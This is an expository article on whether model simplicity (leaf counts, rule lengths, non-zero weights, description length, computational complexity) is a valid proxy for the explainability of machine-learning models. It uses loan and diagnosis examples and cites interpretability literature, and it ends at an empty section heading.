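# Model simplicity as a proxy for explainability

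## The claim that a simpler model is easier to explain

Machine learning researchers often judge how explainable a model is by how simple it is. A model is what a learning program produces from past data to make predictions about new cases. Explainability is an umbrella term for how far people can understand, accept and use a model or its outputs, and many authors call the same thing "interpretability". Researchers use simplicity as a proxy for explainability because it is much easier to measure. Anyone who has the model can count its parts, whereas finding out what people understand requires an experiment on people.

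Suppose a bank trains two decision trees on its records of past loans, to decide which new applications to approve. A decision tree is a branching sequence of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which holds the decision. The first tree has 4 leaves. Its first question is whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year. If they did not, the next question is whether the loan exceeds half their annual income, and the bank refuses the loan if it does and approves it if it does not. If they did miss a payment, the decision depends on whether they have a guarantor. The second tree has 40 leaves and 39 yes-or-no questions, also uses savings, job and length of residence, and is about as accurate. The bank's researchers write a paper calling the first tree more explainable, with the leaf counts as their evidence. They have not asked a loan officer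 or an applicant to do anything with either tree.

"More explainable" could mean that a loan officer would make fewer mistakes when working through the first tree by hand, that a refused applicant would find its reasons more convincing, or that the bank's staff would make better loans with its help. Counting a tree's leaves doesn't measure any of these.

### The kinds of model involved

Most of the research concerns trees and a few similar models, such as rule sets. A rule set, sometimes called a "decision set", is a collection of if-then rules, each with one or more conditions. The 4-leaf tree is easy to rewrite as a rule set: approve if the applicant missed no payment and the loan is at most half of annual income; approve if the applicant missed a payment but has a guarantor; otherwise refuse.

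A linear model works by weighing instead of branching. It computes a score

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

in which each x is a fact about the applicant, such as income or the size of the loan, each w is a weight that the learning program has chosen, and b is a constant. The bank approves when s passes a threshold. A fact whose weight is zero drops out of the formula. A points score is a linear model with small whole numbers for weights, so that a person can do the sum on paper: 3 points for a clean payment record, 2 for a guarantor, minus 2 for a large loan, approve at 2 or more.

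A neural network also computes weighted sums, but in layers. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own weights, adds them up, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total, and passes the result to the next layer. A small network has dozens of weights and a large one has many billions. Individual weights need not correspond to anything a loan officer would recognise.

### Three things that "explainable" can mean

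Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguished several ideas that the literature tends to conflate. They define one model as more comprehensible than another, for a given task, if a human user makes fewer mistakes in applying it to new cases drawn at random from the task's domain. They followed Stephen Muggleton and colleagues, whose 2018 definition scores a single model. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) reproduces that definition, in which the comprehensibility C(S, P) of a program P for a population S is the mean accuracy with which a member of S can use P to classify new material "after brief study and without further sight".

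The score in that formula depends on both the model and the population, so the same tree may score high for loan officers and low for applicants. The words "without further sight" also make it partly a memory test. The definition of Fürnkranz and colleagues does not require memory, and a loan officer would normally have the tree at hand. Muggleton's group also recorded how long people needed to inspect a program, so comprehensibility in the broad sense covers speed as well as accuracy.

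Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it, that is, to agree that it is satisfactory or right. They describe plausibility as inherently subjective, so it has to be measured by asking people. Their example comes from a program that produced rules about why a city has a high quality of living. Users gave high ratings to the rule that many events take place in the city and to the rule that it has hosted the Summer Olympics. They gave low ratings to a rule that required at least one music record made in the city and at least 22 companies or organisations. Anyone can apply all of these rules, and none contradicts what people know about cities, but users found the first two more convincing.

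Prior knowledge also affects justifiability. A model is more justifiable if it violates fewer of the constraints imposed by what the user already knows. A model that predicts temperatures will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is easy to apply but conflicts with what its user knows about weather. Fürnkranz and colleagues treat comprehensibility as a prerequisite of justifiability, and justifiability as a prerequisite of plausibility. This ordering is perhaps too strict, since patients often accept a doctor's explanation that they could not apply themselves.

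The remaining target is usefulness for decisions, which the same paper does not formally define. Its closest concept is pragmatic interpretability, meaning whether the model serves its intended purpose, but this also includes plausibility. Usefulness and plausibility need to be separated because a person may find a model convincing and make worse decisions with it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposes a more workable test, which is to judge an explanation by its end task, for example by whether people who have it identify more errors or discriminate less. One of the paper's examples is a lawyer who examines loan cases for discrimination. For that lawyer, the better tree is the one that helps her find more of the discriminatory refusals, and it could be the larger one if the smaller tree omits the question that reveals the discrimination.

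### How much the claim asserts

The sentence in the bank's paper can also be read as a stronger or weaker claim. On the strongest reading, it means that simplicity is the same thing as explainability. A leaf count would then measure explainability by definition, and no experiment could count against it. The most explainable loan model would be a tree with a single leaf that refuses every applicant. Fürnkranz and colleagues use nearly the same example, a model that always predicts the most common outcome, and observe that it is very easy to interpret but in most cases not very plausible. Few people would defend this definition if asked directly, but a paper that reports only leaf counts and then draws a conclusion about explainability still depends on it, unless the paper can cite evidence from elsewhere.

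A more modest version of the claim is that, within one type of model, smaller models are more comprehensible. This version fits the example of the 4-leaf and 40-leaf trees. Researchers can test it by keeping the type fixed, varying the size, and counting people's mistakes. It can hold for one target and fail for another. Fürnkranz and colleagues dispute it for plausibility, arguing that longer explanations may convince people more, other things being equal, but they do not deny that a short rule may be easier to read.

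Simpler types of model, such as decision trees, are also said to be more comprehensible than complex types, such as neural networks. Craven and Shavlik (1995) began from this idea in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They described what networks learn as "usually incomprehensible to humans" and offered a program, Trepan, as a remedy. Trepan presents inputs to a trained network, records the outputs, and uses them to grow a decision tree that approximates the network's behaviour. Craven and Shavlik called the resulting trees comprehensible.

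The sizes of different types of model can't be compared directly, because nobody knows how many leaves in a tree are equivalent to one weight in a linear model. Doshi-Velez and Kim raise the same problem for sparsity, the property of having few active parts. They ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes, which are stored example cases. Even if trees are generally easier to apply than linear models, a linear model with three weights is surely easier to apply than a tree with ten thousand leaves, so a claim that compares types has to say which sizes it covers.

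Evidence for one of these versions is not evidence for another. If an experiment showed that people cope better with trees than with networks, the bank's researchers would still not know whether people cope better with a tree of 4 leaves than with one of 40. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that conventional wisdom in the field holds both that logical models are more interpretable than other kinds and that simpler logical models are more interpretable than complex ones. They set out to question only the second belief.

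### Where the claim came from

The demand for comprehensible models was originally more than a demand for small ones. In 1983 Ryszard Michalski, an early developer of programs that learn rules from examples, set out a general framework for such learning that included what later authors call the comprehensibility postulate. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Michalski held that the descriptions a program induces should resemble the way people represent knowledge, and he thought adherence to this "crucial". His practical guidance asked for short descriptions, with only a few conditions joined together, but his aim was the resemblance. Fürnkranz and colleagues complain that researchers afterwards rarely did anything about the postulate beyond equating it with simplicity. Doing so was convenient because learning programs already favoured small models for a different reason, to avoid overfitting,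 which means fitting accidents in the training data that will not recur in new cases.

Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), shows how natural it had become to infer comprehensibility from simplicity. It names predictive accuracy and comprehensibility as the two criteria that researchers most often use to evaluate learning systems. Along with Trepan, it presents a program that learns small networks with few connections. Craven writes that this second program "constructs syntactically simple models, thereby facilitating human comprehension", and the sentence gives no other support for the inference. For Trepan's trees, the results tables give accuracy, fidelity to the original network, and complexity, which Craven counts in questions and in references to features, but no table reports a test with people.

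People still make this assumption. The German research centre DFKI maintains an online catalogue of metrics for explanations, with references as recent as 2024. Its entry on size describes smaller explanations as generally easier to understand and more plausible to human users, and so uses size as a proxy for two of the three targets.

*Machine Learning, Clustering, and Polymorphy* (2013) reports an early experiment that tested short descriptions on people (the year is that of the online copy; the software dates from the early 1980s). A program of Michalski's had divided drawings of trains into two groups of five and given each group a brief description. Trains in one group had a short car with a closed top, and trains in the other had either two cars or a car with a jagged top. Supporters of such programs claimed that these categories were more comprehensible because the program looked for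 parsimonious descriptions. None of the 13 people in the experiment could sort the drawings into the program's groups. The experiment had a small sample, used a single set of drawings, and did not compare short descriptions with long ones, but it suggests that a category can have a brief description and still make little sense to people.

Michael Pazzani, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, raised the objection that later authors quote most readily. His *From Computer Data to Human Knowledge* had described a project on decision aids built by data mining, which included work on the comprehensibility of learned models. In 2000, in a passage that Fürnkranz and colleagues reproduce, he wrote that there had been "no study that shows that people find smaller models more comprehensible", and none showing that size was the only thing that mattered.

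The first complaint concerns missing evidence, which later experiments have partly supplied. The second would hold even if smaller models proved easier to understand, because if other properties of a model also affect comprehension, a count of leaves will be misleading whenever those properties change along with the size. Pazzani claimed only that nobody had checked whether smaller models were easier to understand, not that they weren't.

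### Testing with people and without them

What would count as checking? Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the possible evaluations into three kinds, according to who takes part and what they do.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task or a shortened version of it. At the bank, loan officers would decide applications using one tree or the other. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that a good study would include explanations written by people as a baseline. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence about usefulness for decisions, but it is expensive because it takes experts' time.

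Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. In a forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one, which comes close to measuring plausibility. In forward simulation, they receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. This measures simulatability, a person's ability to make such predictions. Predictions are scored against the model's output, not the true outcome, so a participant who correctly predicts that the tree will approve a loan passes even if the borrower later defaults. In counterfactual simulation, participants say what would have to change for the output to change. If the 4-leaf tree refuses an applicant with a missed payment, the correct answer is that the applicant would need a guarantor.

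Functionally grounded evaluation involves no experiments on people. The researcher picks a formal definition of interpretability, such as the number of leaves, and reports how models score on it. This is attractive because even a simple experiment on people takes time and money and usually needs ethical approval. But Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of evaluation most appropriate for types of model, or for regularizers (penalties during training that push a model towards simplicity), that "have already been validated", for instance in human-grounded experiments. Showing that a new method yields sparser models than its rivals, they note, "assumes someone has run human experiments" establishing that sparsity is the right thing to reward. They allow two exceptions, for methods that are not yet mature and for cases in which experiments on people would be unethical.

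The condition is less definite than it sounds, because a proxy that works for one group of users may not work for another. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that someone who must act within minutes at a bedside will have different needs from a scientist who has days to study a model, and they list the question of which proxies suit which applications as an open problem.

Neither exception applies to the bank's researchers, because decision trees are a mature method and asking some loan officers to work through a few applications would harm nobody. To keep the word "explainable", they would have to cite earlier experiments in which people with a comparable task did better with trees of about 4 leaves than with trees of about 40. Alternatively, they could claim only that the first tree is smaller, which the leaf counts are enough to show. This would follow Doshi-Velez and Kim's recommendation that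 the type of evaluation match the claim.

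## How simplicity is measured and where the measures disagree

Almost any count would show that the bank's 4-leaf tree is smaller than its 40-leaf one. The counts start to disagree when models are closer in size or of different types, and researchers have many counts to choose from. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), the review behind DFKI's online catalogue, sorts the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and lists parsimony as one of seven qualities they assess. None of these metrics requires an experiment on people, but the review still calls human evaluation the gold standard for judging whether explanations help anyone.

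### Counting the parts of a model

A decision tree with L leaves whose questions each have two possible answers has L − 1 questions, and so 2L − 1 nodes (questions plus leaves). Such trees therefore rank in the same order whether we count leaves or nodes. Ranking them by depth, the number of questions on the longest path, can give a different order. A tree with 16 leaves has a depth of 4 if all its paths are equally long, and a depth of 15 if one answer to each question leads straight to a leaf.

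The deeper tree may still be quicker to use. The average number of questions per case is

p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + p_L d_L

where d is the number of questions on the way to a leaf and p is the share of cases that end there. If half the remaining cases leave the lopsided tree at each question, its average is about 2, against 4 for the balanced tree.

*Decision Trees with Explainable Rules* (Souza, 2023) observes that work on explainable trees usually minimises depth or the number of nodes. It proposes a further measure, "explanation size", which reflects how many attributes are needed to explain a classification. Three questions about whether income exceeds 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 lengthen a path but involve only one attribute.

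For rule sets, the usual counts are the number of rules and the number of conditions. Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, use the total number of conditions, which they call the "interpretability index":

Int = length(r₁) + length(r₂) + … + length(rₘ)

Here length(r) is the number of conditions in rule r. They concede that 100 rules of one condition each get the same index as a single rule of 100 conditions, "which may be debatable". The two would be very different to use, because a person can apply any one of the short rules at a glance, whereas the long rule applies only when all 100 of its conditions hold.

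Margot and Luta then include the index in a broader interpretability score. They divide the smallest index among the competing programs by each program's own index, then average the result with scores for accuracy and stability. Stability is how similar the rules are when the program learns from a different sample. On one dataset on ozone levels, a regression tree scored 0.56 overall and a program designed to produce few rules scored 0.59, although the tree was roughly eight times as large by the index. The tree scored nearly as well because it was much more stable. Someone who read only the final scores would think the two were about equally interpretable.

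The standard measure of a linear model's simplicity is its number of non-zero weights. Neural network researchers use the same kind of count when they speak of sparsity. The count doesn't depend on the values of the non-zero weights, so a weight of 1 and a weight of 0.3718 each count once.

Another measure is the number of arithmetic operations that a prediction takes, which experimenters have compared with people's performance. A linear model with k non-zero weights needs k multiplications, k additions (including the constant) and one comparison with the threshold, or 2k + 1 operations. A tree needs one operation for each question on the path that the case follows. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that this number can grow much more slowly than the tree. A tree with 10 questions on every path can have 1,024 leaves, and doubling the leaves adds only one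 question per case. Lipton therefore suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the computation needed for a prediction.

The effort needed to understand a prediction can vary even when the model's text stays the same. Otero and Freitas (2015) give the example of a case that fits three rules at once. Two of the rules predict "yes" and had covered 7 and 4 past cases, all of them "yes". The third predicts "no" and had covered one "yes" and five "no". Following the best rule gives "yes", and so does adding up the past cases from all three rules, by 12 to 5. A reader has to study one rule to understand the prediction under the first policy and three under the second, but the number of rules and conditions in the model is the same under both.

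### Putting the counts into a learning program

A learning program can also use such counts to decide which model to produce. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, built a program that chooses a rule set R from a large stock of candidate rules by maximising a weighted sum

λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + … + λ₇f₇(R)

in which each λ is a weight and each f rewards a different property. The first two terms reward brevity:

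f₁(R) = |S| − number of rules in R

f₂(R) = L_max·|S| − total number of conditions in R

S is the collection of condition lists from which the program builds its rules, and L_max is the length of the longest possible rule. Both are included only to keep the terms from going negative. The terms f₃ and f₄ penalise overlap, where two rules apply to the same case, with one term for rules that agree and the other for rules that conflict. The term f₅ counts the outcomes that have at least one rule, so that a diagnostic model is not shortened by dropping a rare disease. For accuracy, f₆ penalises cases where a rule predicts the wrong outcome, and f₇ counts cases where at least one rule predicts the right one.

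The weights determine how much accuracy can offset added complexity. Adding a rule with three conditions lowers the model's score by λ₁ + 3λ₂, plus any penalties for overlap and errors, and raises it by λ₇ for each case that only this rule covers correctly. Lakkaraju and colleagues chose the weights that gave the most accurate predictions on a small part of the data, subject to limits such as at most 15 rules and an average of at most 10 conditions per rule. They did not base the weights on any measurement of how much harder an extra rule or condition makes a model for people to understand, and their user study compared only finished models.

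Which of two models is simpler can depend on the counting convention. Lakkaraju and colleagues print a decision list and a decision set learned from the same medical records. A decision list is a series of rules joined by "else if", so a rule applies only when no earlier one did. As printed, the list has 6 rules with 10 conditions in total, and the set has 7 rules with 18 conditions, so the list is smaller by either count. But Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that a reader has to go through all the earlier rules to understand a later one, so they count the earlier rules' conditions toward the later rule's length. The rules in the list then have lengths of 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10, an average of 6.7, against 2.6 for the set.

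The convention is reasonable for stating exactly when the last rule applies. But it favors decision sets, because it ignores the dependencies between their rules. If a case fits rules for different diseases, or no rule at all, the set needs a tie-breaking procedure or a default answer. Across the paper's three datasets, between 14% and 22% of cases needed one or the other. A reader who finds a rule that fits still has to check the remaining rules for conflicts, and the average rule length does not include that work.

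### One function in several forms

Suppose a doctor diagnoses an illness if at least three of five signs are present. This rule is a function that assigns a positive or negative answer to each of the 32 possible combinations of signs. The doctor can write the same function in several ways.

As a points score, it gives one point for each sign and has a threshold of 3. It has 5 non-zero weights, all equal to 1.

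As a rule set, the diagnosis needs one rule for every group of three signs: positive if signs 1, 2 and 3 are present, or if signs 1, 2 and 4 are present, and so on. There are 10 ways to choose three signs from five, so it takes 10 rules of 3 conditions each, or 30 conditions. No rule can be left out, because a patient with only that rule's three signs would then get the wrong answer. Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2017), in *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification*, learn models of this form, in which a case is positive if it meets all the conditions of at least one rule, and they recommend "a small number of short rules".

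As a decision tree, it tests one sign at a time and stops when it has found three present or three absent. Two paths end after 3 tests, six after 4, and twelve after 5, which makes 20 leaves. Reordering the tests would not reduce the number of leaves, since the signs are interchangeable.

The table gives the counts for this function and for a larger one of the same kind, which requires at least four of seven signs.

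| Form | What is counted | Three of five | Four of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points score | Non-zero weights | 5 | 7 |
| Rule set | Rules | 10 | 35 |
| Rule set | Conditions in total | 30 | 140 |
| Decision tree | Leaves | 20 | 70 |
| Decision tree | Questions per case | 3 to 5 | 4 to 7 |

The points score is the smallest model overall. The rule set comes second if its 10 rules are compared with the tree's 20 leaves, but the tree comes second if the rule set's 30 conditions are counted instead. The tree takes no more effort per case than the score, because it can stop after three questions, while the score requires looking up five signs and adding the points. (A doctor who stops adding once the answer is certain is in effect following the tree.) The rule set is quick for a patient who fits the first rule. For a patient without the illness, all ten rules have to fail, which takes between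 10 and 22 checks if the reader takes the signs in numerical order and abandons each rule at its first unmet condition.

Moving from five signs to seven multiplies the number of leaves by 3.5, but the longest path grows only from 5 questions to 7. Whether the larger tree is less explainable depends on the task. A nurse who applies it to one patient follows a single path of at most 7 questions, while an auditor who has to check that every path is medically sound must read all 70.

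Most of the tree's questions are repeats. If one of the first two signs is present and the other is absent, the remaining questions are the same whichever sign was present, but the tree includes them twice. A decision diagram lets paths merge, so it has only 9 questions for the five signs, compared with 19 in the tree, and 16 for the seven signs, compared with 69. The number of questions for each patient stays the same.

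Linear models are not simpler in general. No points score that uses the same three facts can reproduce the decisions of the bank's 4-leaf tree. The tree approves an applicant with a clean record, a small loan and no guarantor, and one with a missed payment, a large loan and a guarantor. It refuses an applicant with a clean record, a large loan and a guarantor, and one with a missed payment, a small loan and no guarantor. Each pair has one clean record, one small loan and one guarantor, so any points score would give the two pairs the same combined total. It therefore could not place both approved applicants above the threshold and both refused ones below it.

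The counts can also change within a single type of model. If the bank's tree split on the guarantor first, it would need 6 leaves to make exactly the same decisions. A leaf count therefore describes one way of writing a function down, as do counts of rules, conditions and weights. A rule set with 30 conditions and a linear model with 5 weights could be the same function, so the difference in counts may not reflect any difference in the functions' complexity. If they are the same function, an experiment that compares people's performance on the two would measure the effect of the notation.

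### Description length

Description length replaces these separate counts with a common unit, the bit. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the model M that minimises

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to write down the data D for someone who already has the model. If the model predicts well, the second part is short, because only its errors need correcting.

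Suppose a diagnostic rule is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients. Once the number of errors is known, it takes about 282 bits to specify which patients the rule got wrong. For a rule with 40 errors, it takes about 238. The principle favours the more accurate rule as long as writing it down takes fewer than 44 extra bits.

Minimum description length selects the model with the smallest sum L(M) + L(D|M), where L(M) is the length of the model's description and L(D|M) is the length of the data's description given the model. Only L(M) measures the model's own complexity, because L(D|M) depends on how well the model fits the data. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention minimum description length and Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two adequate hypotheses, as common and successful ways to avoid overfitting. Avoiding overfitting is a separate aim from helping people understand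 a model.

L(M) measures every model in bits, but the number of bits still depends on the code used to write the model. A code for rule sets might use 5 bits per rule, one for each sign, to mark whether the rule requires that sign. The ten rules of the three-of-five diagnosis then take 50 bits. A code for statements of the form "at least t of these signs" takes 8 bits for the same diagnosis, 5 to mark the signs and 3 for the threshold. Listing the correct answer for each of the 32 combinations of signs takes 32 bits, fewer than the rule set, although few doctors would want to work from such a list.

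Kolmogorov complexity comes closer to measuring the function itself rather than one way of writing it. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, such as a function's full table of answers, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The constant is negligible for large objects, but for a table of 32 answers it can easily exceed the complexity being measured.

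The more serious difficulty is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, a short program could go through all possible strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. In practice, researchers compress the object as well as they can, which gives only an upper limit. Even the shortest program might take a very long time to run, so low Kolmogorov complexity doesn't imply low effort per prediction.

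### Ranking models by how hard they are to explain

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model's decisions, instead of by counting parts. It considers models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and three main questions, called explainability queries.

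A patient with signs 1 to 4 but not sign 5 is positive under the three-of-five rule. One query is for the minimum change that would reverse the decision. The answer is 2, since the patient would have to lose two signs. Another is for the smallest sufficient reason, the fewest facts that guarantee the decision whatever the rest may be. The answer is 3, since any three of the patient's four signs are enough. The remaining query is for the number of cases consistent with incomplete information that lead to a positive diagnosis. If a doctor knows only that sign 1 is present, the answer is 11 of the 16 possible combinations of the other four signs, because at least two of those signs must be present.

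These answers depend only on the function, so they are the same for the score, the rule set and the tree, but the work of finding them depends on the form. Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more "c-interpretable" than another for a given query if answering the query for the first class belongs to an easier category of computational problem. The easiest category in their results is polynomial time, in which the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The category Σ₂ᵖ is believed to be harder still, and #P is the counterpart of NP for problems that involve counting solutions.

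| Query | Decision trees and diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting positive combinations | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Neural networks are the hardest or joint hardest models to analyze on every query. They can imitate any logical formula, so questions about them are as hard as the corresponding questions about formulas. For a linear model, a program can find the fewest facts that must be reversed to change a decision. It ranks the facts by how strongly each supports the decision, then reverses them from the top until the decision changes. Counting the combinations of facts that produce a positive decision is easy for a tree, because a program can start at the leaves and add up the positive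 combinations on the way back to the first question. For a linear model, it amounts to counting the selections of weights whose sum stays below a limit, which is known to be hard.

One query is easier to answer for trees and another for linear models, so the method gives no overall ranking of the two. The result for counting also depends on the weights. If they are small whole numbers, as in a points score, a program can count the combinations efficiently for a linear model, but the problem remains hard for neural networks. The formal analysis therefore shows a difference that a count of non-zero weights misses.

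Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow and deep networks. The usual complexity classes do not distinguish them, because the queries are already hard for networks with a few layers. Using a finer classification of hard problems, and assuming its levels are distinct, they proved that the minimum-change query is easier for 6-layer networks than for 36-layer ones if the weights have a limited number of digits. The theorem does not establish a difference between 6 and 7 layers.

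*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to explanations of a whole model as well as of single decisions, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends it to models that combine the outputs of several others. According to the 2024 paper, the original criterion counts a model as interpretable if "an explanation can be computed efficiently" and as uninterpretable if not.

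That criterion differs from what a person finds difficult. The theorems describe the worst case in each class and how running time grows with model size. Networks are "hard" as a class, but a computer can answer all three queries about a network with five inputs by trying all 32 possible cases. Conversely, the running time for a tree is measured against the size of the tree. A tree for "at least 26 of 51 signs" would have about 500 trillion leaves, and a method that visits each leaf once would still count as efficient.

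How hard an explanation is to compute is also separate from how hard it is to understand. For a linear model with a thousand inputs, a program can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision, but that reason may consist of 400 facts. For a complicated network, the search might take days and return only two facts, which are easy to understand.

Barceló and colleagues compare a formal notion of interpretability with "folk wisdom", the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. They do not claim that their notion is the right definition of interpretability. Their theorems mostly agree with the common belief, but they ran no experiments with people, so the agreement cannot show that people find trees and linear models easier to interpret.

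## The argument from simplicity to comprehensibility

A count of leaves or weights comes from the model alone, so anyone who offers it as evidence of explainability needs an argument that connects it to people. Researchers seldom write that argument out. A strong version, with comprehensibility as its target, has five steps:

1. To understand a model, a person has to hold its parts in mind.
2. People can hold only a few things in mind at once.
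3. A complexity measure counts the parts that a person has to hold.
4. So people understand a model better when its count is lower.
5. So researchers can report the count instead of testing people.

### Working memory and the parts of a model

Lipton supports the idea that understanding means holding the parts in mind. He suggests that in the strictest sense a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and remarks that on this definition "an interpretable model is a simple model". He then describes simulatability differently, as the ability to work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. A person can have one of these abilities without the other. For example, a loan officer with the bank's 40-leaf tree on paper can work out any prediction while keeping only one question in mind at a time.

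A defender of the argument can reply that an officer can follow a path without understanding the tree. If she only follows paths, she might never notice that the tree rejects almost everyone who has recently changed jobs, because she would have to compare several branches to see it. This is a fair reply, but it changes the definition of comprehensibility. Fürnkranz and colleagues count mistakes, and an officer who follows every path correctly makes none. The premise fits better with the definition from Muggleton's group, which is partly a memory test.

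In 1956 the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments on the limits of immediate memory and concluded that people can repeat back about seven unrelated items. Nelson Cowan's 2001 review put the limit closer to four. People can get round the limit by grouping items into what Miller called chunks. For example, few people can repeat the binary digits 101000100111001110 after hearing them once. But someone who has learned to read each group of three digits as a number from 0 to 7 has to remember only the six numbers 5, 0, 4, 7, 1 and 6.

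Chunks weaken the link between the size of a model and the load on memory. The ten rules for diagnosing an illness from three of five signs contain 30 conditions, far more than anyone can hold in mind, but a reader who notices the pattern can replace them all with "at least three of the five". Ten rules with 30 randomly chosen conditions would be the same size but allow no such shortcut. Chunks also depend on the reader. An experienced loan officer may see an applicant with a missed payment and no guarantor as a single familiar type, while a newcomer has to remember two separate facts. The defender can reply that more parts will usually mean more chunks for any one reader, which is plausible when the parts are unrelated. Experimenters have since tested how chunks affect people's work with rule sets.

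Even a fixed limit on how many parts a person can hold in mind would be a reason to keep a model below some size, but not to expect every further cut to make it easier to understand. If the limit is about seven parts, trees with 3 and 5 leaves both fit within it, and trees with 40 and 400 leaves both exceed it.

### Short directions that are hard to follow

Treating a count as a measure of what a person must hold in mind (step 3) assumes that the parts are about equally demanding. Fürnkranz and colleagues take a counterexample from a cartoon by Randall Munroe, transcribed in Explain xkcd's *Kolmogorov Directions*. A man on the phone tells a caller to get to his home by taking every left turn that doesn't lead onto a "prime-numbered highway or street named for a president". In the caption, he says he worries that step-by-step directions will have "too many steps to remember", so he tries to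 put them in minimal form. He is following the argument from working memory, but his caller will probably get lost, because the one instruction requires checking both conditions at every left turn.

The directions consist of one instruction with two exceptions, so measured by number of parts, they are simpler than a list of 12 ordinary turns. But at every left turn, the driver has to work out which road it leads to and whether that road has a prime number or a president's name. Highway 91 is allowed because 91 is 7 times 13, but Highway 97 is not, because 97 is prime. The list takes longer to read, but each turn requires almost no thought. Some people discussing the cartoon on Explain xkcd misread the directions even with the text in front of them. One applied the prime-number test to streets, and another looked for highways named after presidents.

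There are two ways to defend the premise against this example. One is to argue that the count misses most of the directions' content. A full version would include a test for prime numbers and a list of presidents, so it would no longer be short. The other is to compare only models that use the same set of conditions. If two trees both take their questions from the bank's application form, neither will require number theory, and the number of questions becomes a reasonable guide to the work involved.

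However, that restriction rules out many comparisons. Lipton points out that linear models often need heavily hand-engineered features to perform as well as deep networks, and an engineered feature can hide calculation just as "prime-numbered" does. If the bank's staff combined income, debts, savings and length of residence into a single index, a tree that asked only whether the index exceeded 0.6 would have two leaves, but a loan officer would still have to calculate the index or trust it.

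Extra length can also make an explanation easier to understand. Fürnkranz and colleagues accept that a short model takes less effort to interpret than a longer one of the same kind, much as a paragraph takes less time to read than a page. They add that a page of detailed explanation may be easier to understand than a dense paragraph with the same information.

In a 2014 position paper cited by Fürnkranz and colleagues, the computer scientist Alex Freitas made a more general objection to using model size as the only measure of comprehensibility, though he could accept it as one criterion among several. Size is a syntactic measure that counts a model's conditions without regard to their meaning. Suppose one rule approves applicants whose income is above a certain level, and another approves those whose income is below it. The rules are equally short, but the second would baffle a loan officer.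 Freitas therefore discussed monotonicity constraints, which require a prediction to move in only one direction as a feature increases, so that a higher income never counts against an applicant.

### Small models that explain little

The smallest possible model always predicts the most common outcome, so nobody could make a mistake in applying it. It is therefore consistent with the claim that a lower count means better understanding (step 4), as long as "understanding" means comprehensibility. But the model treats all borrowers alike, so it is a counterexample if understanding includes some idea of why certain borrowers default.

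Restricting the claim to models of equal accuracy does not always solve the problem. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a model which predicts that tomorrow's temperature will be roughly the same as today's. It is easy to apply and agrees with experience, but they doubt that anyone would find it a satisfying explanation for a weather forecast. In a place with settled weather, it might predict as well as a much more elaborate model without explaining what makes the temperature change.

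Lipton argues that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. A network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has 8 weights and 3 constants. A person with a calculator can work out its prediction in 19 steps: 8 multiplications, 8 additions and 3 uses of a fixed function or threshold. A tree with ten questions on every path has 1,023 questions. Someone who had to take in the whole model would find the network's 11 numbers easier.

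The comparison is evidence against the belief that trees are inherently interpretable. The network comes out ahead only because it is small, so the comparison does not show that size is unimportant. The tree also has the advantage of needing only ten answers per case, and each of its questions can have a plain meaning, whereas a person who can calculate the outputs of the network's middle units may have no idea what they represent. Step 4 is defensible only if it is limited to models of the same type that use the same features and are about equally accurate.

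Within those limits, large differences in size probably do matter. *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an earlier KDnuggets essay by the same author, considers a linear model that predicts diabetes. If the model has only a few features, a sentence about sugar intake, body mass and exercise may explain a prediction fairly well. If it has a million features and the evidence is spread among all of them, a sentence about the most prominent few might not describe the prediction faithfully.

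However, the same essay describes how a short model can mislead. If the data include blood glucose, which predicts diabetes much better than sugar intake does, the learning program will shift weight from sugar intake to blood glucose. If sugar intake drops out altogether, the model becomes shorter, and a reader could apply it without mistakes but wrongly conclude that sugar has nothing to do with diabetes.

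### Why a correlation is not enough to replace a test

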